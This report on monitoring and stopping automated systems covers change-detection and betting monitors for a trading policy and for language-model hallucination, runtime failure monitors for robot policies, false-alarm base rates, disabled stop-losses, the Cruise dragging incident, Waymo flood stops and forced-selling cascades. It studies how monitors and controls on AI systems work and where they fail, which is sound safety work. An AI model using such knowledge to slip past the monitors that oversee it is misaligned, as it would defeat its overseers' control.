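The mathematician Gary Lorden proposed a standard for judging such rules in 1971, as the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. Among all rules that average at least γ observations between false alarms, the best is the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case. The cumulative-sum rule meets this standard exactly. When γ is large, its delay is about

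ln γ / D

where D is the average amount of evidence in each observation after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to false statements by language models, gives the intuition: the monitor has to collect ln γ units of evidence before it raises an alarm, and each observation supplies D units. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds a fixed amount, ln 10/D, to the delay. A similar bound holds if the firm limits the chance of a false alarm over a set period, according to *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025).

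For a policy that loses its edge, D is half the square of the Sharpe ratio. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, that is 0.5 units a year, or 0.002 per trading day. The next table uses Landriault and colleagues' formula to compare the average wait under the cumulative sum with that under a limit on the account's fall from its peak. The standard deviation is again 10 per cent, and the policy loses its edge when the account is at a peak.

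| Average time between false stops | Average delay, cumulative-sum rule | Loss limit with the same rate of false stops | Average delay, loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6 years | 7.5% | 0.6 years |
| 5 years | 1.7 years | 13% | 1.7 years |
| 10 years | 2.4 years | 16% | 2.5 years |
| 20 years | 3.4 years | 19% | 3.6 years |
| 100 years | 6.1 years | 27% | 7.1 years |

The cumulative-sum rule is only slightly faster. A limit on the fall from the peak is itself a cumulative-sum rule, set to detect a policy that now loses as fast as it used to earn. The delays are long mainly because daily returns contain very little evidence about the edge. By comparison, the hallucination paper estimates that its 33 measurements supply about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes. The policy's returns would take 1,750 trading days, or seven years, to supply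 as much.

One published result sounds better than this, but it comes with regular false alarms. Yashchin and two co-authors showed that a cumulative-sum rule can detect, in 40 months, a fund manager who merely matches the market. This isn't comparable to the often-repeated claim that investors need 40 years to determine whether a manager beats the market, because 40 years is roughly how long it takes to establish a small edge with high confidence. If good managers beat the market by half a standard deviation a year, the formulas behind the table imply that the 40-month rule gives about one false alarm every seven years for each good manager. That may be acceptable when an alarm only prompts a closer look. Morgan Stanley's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) reports that the firm's Portfolio Solutions Group uses a modified version of the rule to monitor managers, and that no independent party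 has tested this version.

A firm can instead limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) does this with a monitor that bets pretend money that the model's error rate is above the allowed level. If the error rate is acceptable, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. The fixed 15 per cent limit has the same guarantee and shows its drawback. If a policy gains 30 per cent and then loses its edge, it must lose the whole gain and another 15 points before the limit stops it.

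*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) measured the drawbacks of this kind of caution. In its system, an AI agent proposes trading signals, and a betting test that the agent cannot alter determines which ones are used. On ten years of Chinese share prices, with a simple script making the proposals, the test accepted an average of 11.7 inadequate signals per run, compared with 86 to 196 for three looser tests. But approving good signals took about 500 trading days. Partly because of this delay, the resulting portfolio had a lower Sharpe ratio than one built without the test.

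### What the firm's own limits can do

The invented policy gains $500,000 on about 55 per cent of ordinary days and loses $500,000 on the rest. From this we can calculate how often bad luck alone would set off each step of the firm's trigger-to-action map. The figures below use end-of-day results, start each count from a new peak, and assume that the firm keeps trading at full size.

| Trigger | Average wait if the policy is working | Average wait if it has lost its edge | False triggers for each rare condition |
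|---|---|---|---|
| Warn, $3 million | 69 days | 42 days | 29 |
| Reduce, $5 million | 256 days | 110 days | 8 |
| Freeze, $7.5 million | 919 days | 240 days | 2 |
| Close out, $10 million | 2,826 days | 420 days | 0.7 |

Bad luck causes a close-out about once in 11 years, and forced selling causes one about once in eight years. The head of risk therefore cannot assume that a close-out means a failure, although the speed of the loss is a useful clue. Twenty more losing days than winning ones can add up to a $10 million loss over several months, but ordinary results cannot produce a loss that large in a single day.

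If the policy slowly loses its edge, the limit takes 420 trading days on average, or more than a year and a half, to stop it. Halving positions at $5 million, as the map requires, would delay the stop further. A lower limit would act faster but would mostly stop a policy that still works.

The $10 million limit is still worth having whether or not anyone can diagnose the fault, because containing the rare loss adds $24,000 a day to the firm's average result. This gain depends on the firm being able to sell before prices jump past the limit. False close-outs would cost about $370 a day on average, even if each one cost $1 million in trading costs and a day's lost profit. To tell whether the policy is at fault, the head of risk needs evidence besides the size of the loss, such as the orders the policy placed and the market data it received.

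## Can a monitor recognise a rare condition before harm is done?

Market data and the policy's orders can be used to explain a loss afterwards, and might also provide a warning beforehand. In the invented incident, large funds started selling at 10:00, the policy bought at 10:10, and the first loss trigger fired at 10:30. A monitor that recognised forced selling within ten minutes could have blocked the purchase, and the firm would have lost almost nothing.

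Many recent tests of such monitors use robots, which can fail thousands of times in a simulator without damaging anything. Some of these robots run on *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate," into movements.

### Three kinds of early signal

One kind of monitor measures how unfamiliar the current situation is. Comparing raw images works poorly, because a passing shadow changes more pixels than a missing screw. Most monitors of this kind therefore compare *features*, the lists of numbers into which the policy's own network converts an image. *SAFE* (2025) tests several versions, including a simple one that stores the features from past runs and measures how far the current features are from them. Its score is the distance to the nearest successful runs minus the distance to the nearest failed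 runs. A high score means that the current situation resembles past failures more than past successes.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is without any examples of failure. It uses two small networks, one with fixed random settings and one trained to reproduce the first network's output on situations from successful runs. Their outputs differ more in unfamiliar situations, so the difference serves as the score.

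Another kind of monitor estimates the policy's uncertainty by sampling several actions for the same situation and measuring how much they differ. A simple measure of spread can mislead, because a robot may pass an obstacle on the left or the right and succeed either way. Römer and colleagues therefore use entropy, which stays low when the sampled actions form a few tight groups and rises when they scatter. Other monitors compare successive plans. A robot typically plans many movements ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so a large difference where two plans overlap suggests that the policy is no longer pursuing the task consistently.

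The probabilities that a policy assigns to its own output are a weak sign of failure. On new tasks in *SAFE*'s simulations, they ranked a failed run above a successful one only 54 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Sampling several actions worked better, but drawing ten samples instead of one slowed one policy by a factor of 1.5 and another by 2.2.

The remaining kind of monitor predicts failure directly. Developers label past runs as successes or failures and train a second network to use the policy's features to tell them apart. Most failed runs begin normally, but *SAFE* labels every moment of a failed run as failure, including many when nothing was wrong. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train only on the part of a run before the failure. They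 argue that later moments teach a network to recognise a run that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail.

### Choosing the threshold

All three kinds of monitor produce a score, and developers usually set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, the ranking method that KnowNo uses to decide when to ask for help. To guarantee false alarms in at most 10 per cent of successful runs, a developer with 19 such runs records the highest score from each and sets the threshold at the 18th lowest of those 19 scores.

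Scores often rise and fall in a regular pattern during a run, so a single threshold can be too strict at one point and too lax at another. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a threshold that varies with time. At each step, the threshold is the average score from one group of successful runs plus a margin based on how far a second group's scores strayed from that average.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that these guarantees apply only to successful runs in familiar conditions. They also set no minimum on how many failures the monitor catches, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy them.

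Podolinsky and colleagues use labelled failures to search for a threshold that meets two targets, a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures caught in time. If no threshold meets both, their method returns none. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, depending on the targets. In the trials where the method found a threshold, both targets held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86 per cent of those trials, compared with at most 21 per cent for the usual methods.

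### How well the monitors work

Römer and colleagues tested their monitor on five tasks, three in simulation and two with real robots, which folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. To cause failures, they changed conditions such as the size of a block or the starting position of the chair. The table compares alarms that require both unfamiliarity and uncertainty with alarms that require only one of them. It gives the time of the alarm as a share of the longest run allowed.

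| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs interrupted | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, strict threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals, loose threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal, strict threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal, loose threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Earlier warnings came with more false alarms. The last rule caught every failure because it raised an alarm on nearly every run. The developers aimed for false alarms in 1 to 10 per cent of successful runs, but even the rule with the fewest false alarms interrupted 16 per cent, probably because many of the scenes had changed. They also chose their settings by performance on these same five tasks, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the rules work.

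An alarm at 30 per cent of the allowed time can still come after the robot has dropped the block. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore counted an alarm only if it came no later than the failure. Google's Gemini model marked the moment of failure in each video, so some of those times may be wrong. The next table shows the share of failures caught in time, averaged over thresholds that interrupt between 0 and 40 per cent of successful runs. Alarms unrelated to the outcome would score 20 per cent at most.

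| Signal | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new skill | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure, trained on the run-up to failures | 67.8% | 39.0% | 47.6% | 25.8% |
| Predicted failure, trained on whole runs | 62.5% | 30.1% | 44.5% | 25.1% |
| Distance from past runs | 71.2% | 15.9% | 43.0% | 19.6% |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 24.6% | 21.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

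The distance measure worked best on familiar simulated tasks and was no better than chance when the robot needed a new skill. Predicted failure did better, but was only slightly above chance on a real robot with a new task. These results are discouraging for detecting rare conditions, which by definition resemble the unfamiliar cases more than the familiar ones.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) report a more favourable result in *FailureSpot*. They trained a monitor on three simulated tasks, with people marking when each failure began, and tested it on seven others. At its most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average start of a failure, but many alarms could still have been late if a few were very early. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested the method on other policies, it scored between 20 and 45 per cent on new simulated tasks.

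Even an alarm that comes before the visible mistake may be too late to help. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot at many points in each run and restarted it from those points, 128,340 times in all. They called a point recoverable if the robot had at least an even chance of finishing the task from there. For one policy, only 14 of 66 failed runs had any recoverable point when the robot carried on as before. Adding a fixed recovery move, in which the robot freezes, lets go and pulls back, raised that number to 34.

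In those 34 runs, the last recoverable point typically came at step 64 of 220. A simple monitor that checked how long the robot's hand had been still caught 88 per cent of that policy's failures, but at step 133 on average. Alarms at random moments would also have come too late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures, so this comparison makes the monitor look slightly worse than it is. A better recovery move might make recovery possible for longer.

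### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

When a share index reaches a record high, its level is higher than any in the trading policy's ten years of data, yet the policy may still trade well. A monitor that stopped the policy whenever the level was unfamiliar would stop it at every new record. *SAFE* criticises monitors that treat every new situation as a failure, because general-purpose robots are supposed to cope with new tasks. In Römer and colleagues' tests, one monitor that checked only for unfamiliar images interrupted 76 per cent of successful runs.

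The opposite error, mistaking a rare condition for a familiar one, is worse. A 1 per cent fall caused by forced selling can look exactly like the 1 per cent falls that reversed within the hour. They differ in who is selling and why, but if the policy receives only prices, no calculation on its inputs can tell them apart. The firm would need another source of information, such as the number of buyers waiting near the last price.

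A monitor that uses the policy's own features can have the same blind spot. These features are useful because training has taught the network to drop details that do not affect its decisions, such as shadows. But if the network has also learned to drop a detail that matters only in a rare condition, two situations that differ only in that detail have identical features, so the distance between them is zero. KataGo's misplaced confidence in its rings may be a similar case.

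Römer and colleagues require two different signals before the monitor raises an alarm. This reduces false alarms in new but harmless situations, because a policy that handles a new situation well tends to produce consistent actions. It also makes missed failures more likely. A policy that is confidently wrong in a familiar-looking situation sets off neither signal.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of rare conditions and misfires in 1 per cent of normal situations, which is far better than any of the robot monitors. If the rare condition occurs once in 10,000 situations, a million situations will include:

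| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rare condition | 100 | 99 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 per cent. In general, if the condition has probability π, the monitor catches a share t of cases and misfires on a share f of normal ones, the chance that an alarm is right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about one in 10,000, the same as the frequency of the condition. The firm could nearly achieve this by adding a second monitor with the same error rates and acting only when both fired, if the monitors' mistakes were independent. Their mistakes seldom are, because an unusual but harmless morning can set off both monitors.

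Robots fail often in tests, which makes a monitor's alarms look more reliable than they would be if failures were rare. Suppose a monitor catches 91 per cent of failures and also interrupts 35 per cent of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, 72 per cent of its alarms are correct. If one run in 10,000 fails, only about one alarm in 3,800 is correct.

A monitor whose alarms are usually false may still be worth having if failures cost enough. Suppose the trading firm's monitor checks once a day, early enough to prevent the purchase, with the 99 and 1 per cent rates above. Forced selling occurs on one day in 2,000, so about 19 alarms in 20 are false. Each false alarm costs an ordinary day's profit, $50,250 on average, so false alarms cost about $500 a day over the long run. Preventing 99 per cent of the $12 million losses saves about $5,900 a day. But if the monitor checked every minute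 and misfired 1 per cent of the time, it would raise about four false alarms in a 390-minute trading day, and the policy would hardly ever trade.

The robots in Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests present the reverse case. All the failures were runs that reached the time limit, with nothing broken, and the cost model treats a reset as ten times as expensive as a typical successful run. Stopping a doomed run at the very start therefore saves only about 0.23 of a reset, while a false alarm wastes about 1.24. With 13.7 per cent of runs failing, even a perfect detector of failures breaks even only if its false-alarm rate stays below

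(0.137 × 0.23) / (0.863 × 1.24), or about 2.9 per cent.

This limit ranged from 2.0 to 3.3 per cent across the two main policies. One monitor that was designed to raise false alarms on 5 per cent of successful runs raised them on 26.5 per cent. No monitor clearly lowered the total cost for either main policy, though one lowered it slightly for a weakened policy that failed 34 per cent of the time.

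The 99 per cent detection rate is also very hard to establish. By the rule for clean tests, the monitor would have to detect about 300 days of forced selling without a miss before the firm could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. At one such day every eight years, that would take 2,400 years. The firm would have to test the monitor on simulated crises, which may differ from the next real one.

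### Betting against the policy

A monitor can reduce false alarms by gathering evidence over many observations, but it must then decide when it has enough. An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for this. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the number of observations must be fixed in advance, and that checking the result along the way makes the test invalid. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) observes that a deployed model produces predictions continuously and that its owners may stop or update it at any time. The 6.8 per cent loss limit had a similar flaw.

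A betting monitor, like the one that tested a model's error rate, stays valid however often anyone checks it. Suppose the trading policy forecasts a range for the index's move each minute, and one move in ten should fall outside it. The monitor starts with $1 of pretend money and bets that the forecasts are wrong. Its money doubles each time a move falls outside the range and shrinks to eight-ninths each time a move stays inside.

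If the forecasts are right, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025), which applies the idea to clinical trials, explains that no betting strategy can systematically build up wealth when there is no effect to detect. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore again at most 1 in 20, and the chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this property to monitor deployed models, multiplying the results of successive bets and raising an alarm when the product reaches a preset level.

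If the forecasts have gone wrong, the money grows. These are approximate average times to an alarm.

| Share of moves outside the range | Alarm at $20 | Alarm at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 minutes | 156 minutes |
| 50% | 10 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 100% | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

If every move from 10:10 onwards fell outside the range, a monitor that started with $1 at 10:10 would reach $1,000 by 10:20, ten minutes before the first loss trigger. The policy would already have started buying by then.

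The monitor also has to be reset periodically. While the forecasts are good, its money dwindles, typically to less than a millionth of a dollar by the end of a normal trading day, and it would then need many more winning bets to raise an alarm. Restarting with $1 every morning solves this, but the limit on false alarms then applies to each day separately. With an alarm threshold of $20, the firm might get as many as 12 false alarms a year on average, and with a threshold of $1,000, no more than one every four years.

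The calculation requires the chance of an outside move to be one in ten in every minute, whatever happened in earlier minutes. Real markets break this condition because large moves cluster. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tested related change detectors on real forecast streams, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The system's response to its alarms then caused damage too. The paper recommends that developers publish how often a monitor fires on clean data alongside any guarantee they claim for it.

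A more specific bet can avoid some false alarms. In a recession, borrowers of all kinds default more often, which would set off a monitor that counted defaults even if the lender's model could still tell risky loans from safe ones. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes the number of defaults in each month as given and tests only whether they fell on the loans that the model had rated as risky. The trading firm could similarly try to distinguish a market that is merely turbulent from one in which its policy's forecasts no longer work.

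### Monitors that are switched off

A monitor gives no protection if it is not running or if its alarms have no effect. No program enforced Knight's position limit, and AllPath's stop-losses ignored strategies with the wrong status label. The 13-day stop-loss outage in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* happened because the company, Hygentra, set a configuration flag during an infrastructure migration. The flag also disabled the agents' profit targets, so the agents lacked their normal exits on two days when Bitcoin rose more than 7 per cent, two of its three largest daily moves in the study.

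When the system resumed, it recorded old stops at the levels originally declared. Someone who read only those entries could have concluded that the stops had worked as planned. Hygentra now advises investors to ask an agent's builder for a log of changes and outages as well as the trades.

A *heartbeat*, the regular signal that a monitor sends to show that it is running, would detect a crash but might miss a flag like Hygentra's, because a program can keep sending the signal while a setting elsewhere prevents it from selling. A more useful heartbeat reports the time of the latest price the monitor has read, the number of open positions, and the number of those with a stop that can execute. If the last two numbers differ, at least one position is unprotected.

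The firm could test the whole chain with drills, in which it opens a tiny position in a separate account, feeds the monitor a false loss, and checks that the position closes. The account has to be separate so that test data cannot affect live prices, as it did at Knight in 2011. Suppose the stop breaks unnoticed once in 500 trading days on average, and forced selling occurs once in 2,000. Without drills, there is an 80 per cent chance that the stop breaks before the first forced selling. If the firm runs a drill every 20 days and immediately repairs any fault it finds, a fault lasts ten days on average, and the chance that the stop is broken when forced selling begins is about 2 per cent. Daily drills reduce that chance to about 0.1 per cent.

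The firm also has to decide what to do when it does not know whether the monitor works. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component whose observations are missing report its status as "unknown" or degraded, so that other parts of the system do not treat the missing observations as a sign of normal operation. The firm's trigger-to-action map should include "unknown" as a separate trigger, with the same default as a missing heartbeat, which is to accept only orders that shrink a position.

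The same default suits planned maintenance. If the setting that disables the stops also blocks new purchases, an engineer cannot turn off the protection while the policy is still able to buy. The setting could also expire after an hour unless someone renews it, so keeping the stops off throughout a 13-day migration would require a new decision every hour.

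## When stopping does harm of its own

A safe state is useful only if the system can reach it without hurting anyone. For a driverless taxi, reaching a safe state usually means leaving the traffic lane. On 2 October 2023, a taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 6 metres along a San Francisco street while trying to leave its lane.

### The Cruise collision

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned into a crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. At about 9:30 p.m., the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light. A pedestrian crossing against her signal walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her with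 its left front wheel. The Nissan's driver fled.

The car had a trigger-to-action map for collisions. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the response depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the impact seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was. The table compares what the system registered with Exponent's reconstruction of what had happened.

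| Question | What the system registered | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| What did the car hit? | Something other than a vehicle, which the map treats as a person | A person |
| Where was the impact? | On the side of the car | At the front |
| Is the car already in an acceptable place to stop? | No | Yes, in the outermost lane |
| Is anyone under the car? | It briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them | Yes |

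The car wrongly registered a side impact because, just before the collision, its laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The collision program located the impact from her last tracked position, which was beside the car. A frontal impact with a person would have triggered an emergency stop, but the set response to a side impact was milder: pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its street map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it moved off to look for a place to stop. If either the impact location or the map label had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

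The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over, reaching 12 km/h with her underneath. Pulling over protects a car and its passengers from other traffic, but it is safe only if the space around and under the car is clear. This car had no passengers. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so a monitor that checked only for malfunctions would not have detected a problem. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

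A different trigger ended the dragging. Cruise's cars had five "degraded states" for malfunctions. In order of increasing severity, the car would finish its shift, return to base for repair, pull over, slow gradually while steering somewhere safe, or brake quickly in its lane. The woman's body held the car back, and one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. That mismatch put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact, and it stopped three seconds later. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. A check on the wheels limited the harm even though no part of the system had recognised that a person was there, which supports the case for simple triggers.

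Whether the car could have avoided hitting her is disputed. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact. It also calculated that a braking command sent when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, would have prevented the collision. The car sent its command about half a second later. Koopman takes the calculation as proof that stopping in time was physically possible.

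The dragging is easier to assess. The car stopped, then moved again before anyone had checked whether a person was trapped underneath. Waiting half a minute on a city street does little harm compared with driving over a trapped person, which can kill. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, despite public pressure to keep roads clear. He suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design, because critics had attacked Cruise over cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

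Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its units and reported that, with the new version, the car would have stayed stationary in this incident.

### Cars stopped in traffic

A stopped car can also cause harm by blocking traffic. During a storm on 18 November 2026, water spouted from manhole covers on Oak Street in San Francisco and flooded two lanes. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a Waymo stopped in front of the water at about 10:20 a.m. and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A bystander who filmed it said the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

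A single stopped car can do a lot of harm on a partly flooded road. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour arrive at a flooded stretch where two lanes are still passable, and each lane can carry 700 an hour. Traffic is slow but moves. If one car stops and blocks a lane, the queue grows by 500 cars an hour. The car is in a stable, stopped condition, which is the usual definition of a safe state for a driverless car, but that definition leaves out the people stuck behind it, who might include an ambulance crew.

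A rider elsewhere in the city said that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half, that it had pulled over more than ten times, and that he could no longer reach the company's support staff. Each stop may have been reasonable by itself, but together they kept him out in a flood for much longer than a normal trip. A fallback that relies on remote help also works poorly when a storm leaves many cars and riders needing it at once.

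Waymo paused its service at around 11 o'clock, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. The Oak Street car got stuck about 40 minutes before the pause. Another car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, but the register does not give the time, so this may have happened before or after the pause. A pause prevents new trips, but it does not help a car already standing in water, and every other car on the road still needs a dry route to a parking place.

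Driving on can do more harm than stopping. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over software that might not stop for flooded lanes. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that an empty Waymo then drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. If a developer makes its cars stop more readily for water, fewer will drive into floods but more will block the road, unless the cars also get better at distinguishing puddles from floods or at turning round.

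Waymos caught in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July apparently ran out of charge and stopped in the road, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to reach and remove them. Even a stopped car uses power, so a jam drains batteries, and each car that runs out of charge lengthens the jam for the others. Barmann compares the flood with this episode and with the December 2025 blackout.

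### How one forced sale causes another

Trading firms can get into a similar loop. When a firm's stop-out rule makes it sell a large position, the price falls, which may push another firm past its own limit.

Suppose five funds each hold the same shares, and each sells everything when the price has fallen by a set amount from 100. Their thresholds are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points. Each fund's sale lowers the price by another 1.5 points. Bad news then takes the price down by 5 points, to 95:

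1. The first fund sells, and the fall reaches 6.5 points.
2. This passes the second fund's threshold of 6, and its sale takes the fall to 8 points.
3. The third and fourth funds, with thresholds of 7 and 8, both sell, and the fall reaches 11 points.
4. The last fund sells, and the price ends 12.5 points down, at 87.5.

The news accounts for 5 points of the fall and the stops for 7.5. Four of the five funds sold only because others had. Yet every stop followed its rule, and no fund could have predicted the outcome from its own account, because it did not know the others' thresholds. The closing-out cost in the earlier loss bound therefore depends on how many other firms are closing out at the same time.

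The chain continues as long as each sale pushes the price down to the next threshold or below it. The next table shows what happens if the funds space their thresholds more widely, or if each fund sells half its shares at its original threshold and the rest after the price falls another 3 points.

| Rule | Total fall after bad news of 5 points | Total fall after bad news of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
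| No stops | 5 | 10 |
| Sell everything at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Sell everything at 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| Sell half at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and half 3 points later | 5.75 | 17.5 |

Both changes nearly eliminate the cascade after a moderate shock. Neither helps after a severe one in this example, because the news alone pushes the price past so many thresholds that the remaining sales follow. The example also assumes that nobody buys as the price falls. In practice, such buyers would shorten many cascades, though they were scarce in the invented incident.

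A cascade of this kind occurred in August 2007 among funds that used statistical models to pick shares. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) draws on research by Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who found that forced selling by one or more large funds spread losses to many others. The funds had no formal connection, but they held similar shares, so one fund's sales lowered the value of another's holdings.

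Learned policies could make this more common if firms train them on the same data, but the evidence so far is thin. In a simulation by Aldridge and Krawciw, the chance that two trading agents lose money in the same period rises from 39.2 per cent in calm markets to 79.3 per cent under stress. They describe the simulation as an illustration and chose its settings to produce these figures. Most of the rise comes from their assumption that each agent loses money in 60 per cent of calm periods and 85 per cent of stressed ones. Two independent agents would then both lose money in 36 per cent of calm periods and 72 per cent of stressed ones (0.6² and 0.85²). The model also leaves out the effect of the agents' own sales on prices, so it can't produce a cascade.

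### China's circuit breaker of January 2016

A market-wide trading halt, or circuit breaker, temporarily prevents forced sales, but it can give people a reason to sell before it starts. China introduced one on 1 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5 per cent from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 per cent.

The index triggered both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. The second time, it fell 5 per cent within the first quarter of an hour, which halted trading. The fall reached 7 per cent a minute or two after trading resumed, less than half an hour after the market opened. That evening the regulator suspended the mechanism, which had been in force for four trading days.

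The regulator said that the breaker had produced a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell as the threshold approaches, though it had not been the main cause of the fall. An investor who may need cash this afternoon and sees the index down 6 per cent has a strong reason to sell now, because at 7 per cent nobody can sell until tomorrow. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing modelled this mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, a breaker raises volatility and makes the price more likely to reach the threshold.

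But investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, manufacturing data were poor, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Prices might have fallen 7 per cent on both days without a breaker. Two days of data are too few to show whether the breaker added to the selling. The speed of the final drop on 7 January fits either explanation, since orders from worried sellers would have built up during the halt anyway.

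The gap of 2 percentage points between the thresholds looks like a clearer mistake. After the first halt, a small further move would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to do so immediately. US exchanges pause trading when the S&P 500 index has fallen 7 per cent, pause it again at 13 per cent and close at 20 per cent. In March 2020 the index reached the first threshold on four days but never reached the second. This fits the view that wide gaps help, but central banks were also intervening that month, and American and Chinese investors differ in many ways.

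### Automatic deleveraging in October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a stop that can close the positions of traders who have done nothing wrong. Many customers trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and have no expiry date. A trader puts up collateral worth a fraction of the contract, and the exchange closes the position if losses use up most of the collateral. When prices fall too fast for the exchange to find buyers, the loss can exceed the collateral. An insurance fund usually covers the difference. If the fund is not enough, the exchange uses *automatic deleveraging*, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side to cancel out the losers' positions.

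On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions within a day. Several exchanges used automatic deleveraging.

Unlike a forced sale, this mechanism does not push the price down further, because the exchange matches a losing position directly with a winning one instead of sending an order to the market. It stops the cascade by moving some of the cost to the traders on the winning side.

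For some winners, that cost is more than lost profit. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of a coin and has an equally large futures position that gains when the coin falls. The two cancel out, so the trader is protected. The coin then falls 30 per cent, and the exchange closes the futures position to reduce its own risk. The trader keeps the $300,000 gain but now owns $700,000 of a falling coin without protection. If the price drops another 20 per cent before the trader can react, the trader loses $140,000.

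The order in which an exchange closes positions affects how many traders lose positions they were using for protection. Exchanges commonly rank winning traders by profit and leverage (the size of a position relative to its collateral) and start at the top. If an exchange has to close $10 million and a hundred winners hold $1 million each, it closes ten positions completely under this ranking. Under a proportional rule, it would close a tenth of each position, and every trader using one for protection would keep 90 per cent of it.

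Tarun Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025) proves that no autodeleveraging rule can guarantee the exchange's solvency, its revenue and fairness to traders all at once. Chitra tested alternative rules on data from Hyperliquid, an exchange that closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes on 10 October, and argues that the exchange's ranking took more from winning traders than solvency required. Because the test replays one day's trades, it cannot show how traders would have behaved if they had known a different rule applied.

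### Making stops less harmful

Reducing a position in stages and spacing thresholds widely both help in the five-fund example. The contrast between China and the United States weakly supports wide spacing. A single firm can choose its own stages but not the spacing of thresholds across the market. A regulator who could see every firm's limits might notice that many of them cluster at the same level, which is one argument for having firms report them confidentially.

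However, a milder response is not always safer. In Cruise's map, pulling over ranked as less severe than an emergency stop because the system classified the collision as less serious. Waymo's smaller fleet on 18 November presumably meant fewer cars in the way, but one car was enough to block a lane. Designers therefore need to check how each step affects people outside the system, as well as how much it restricts the policy.

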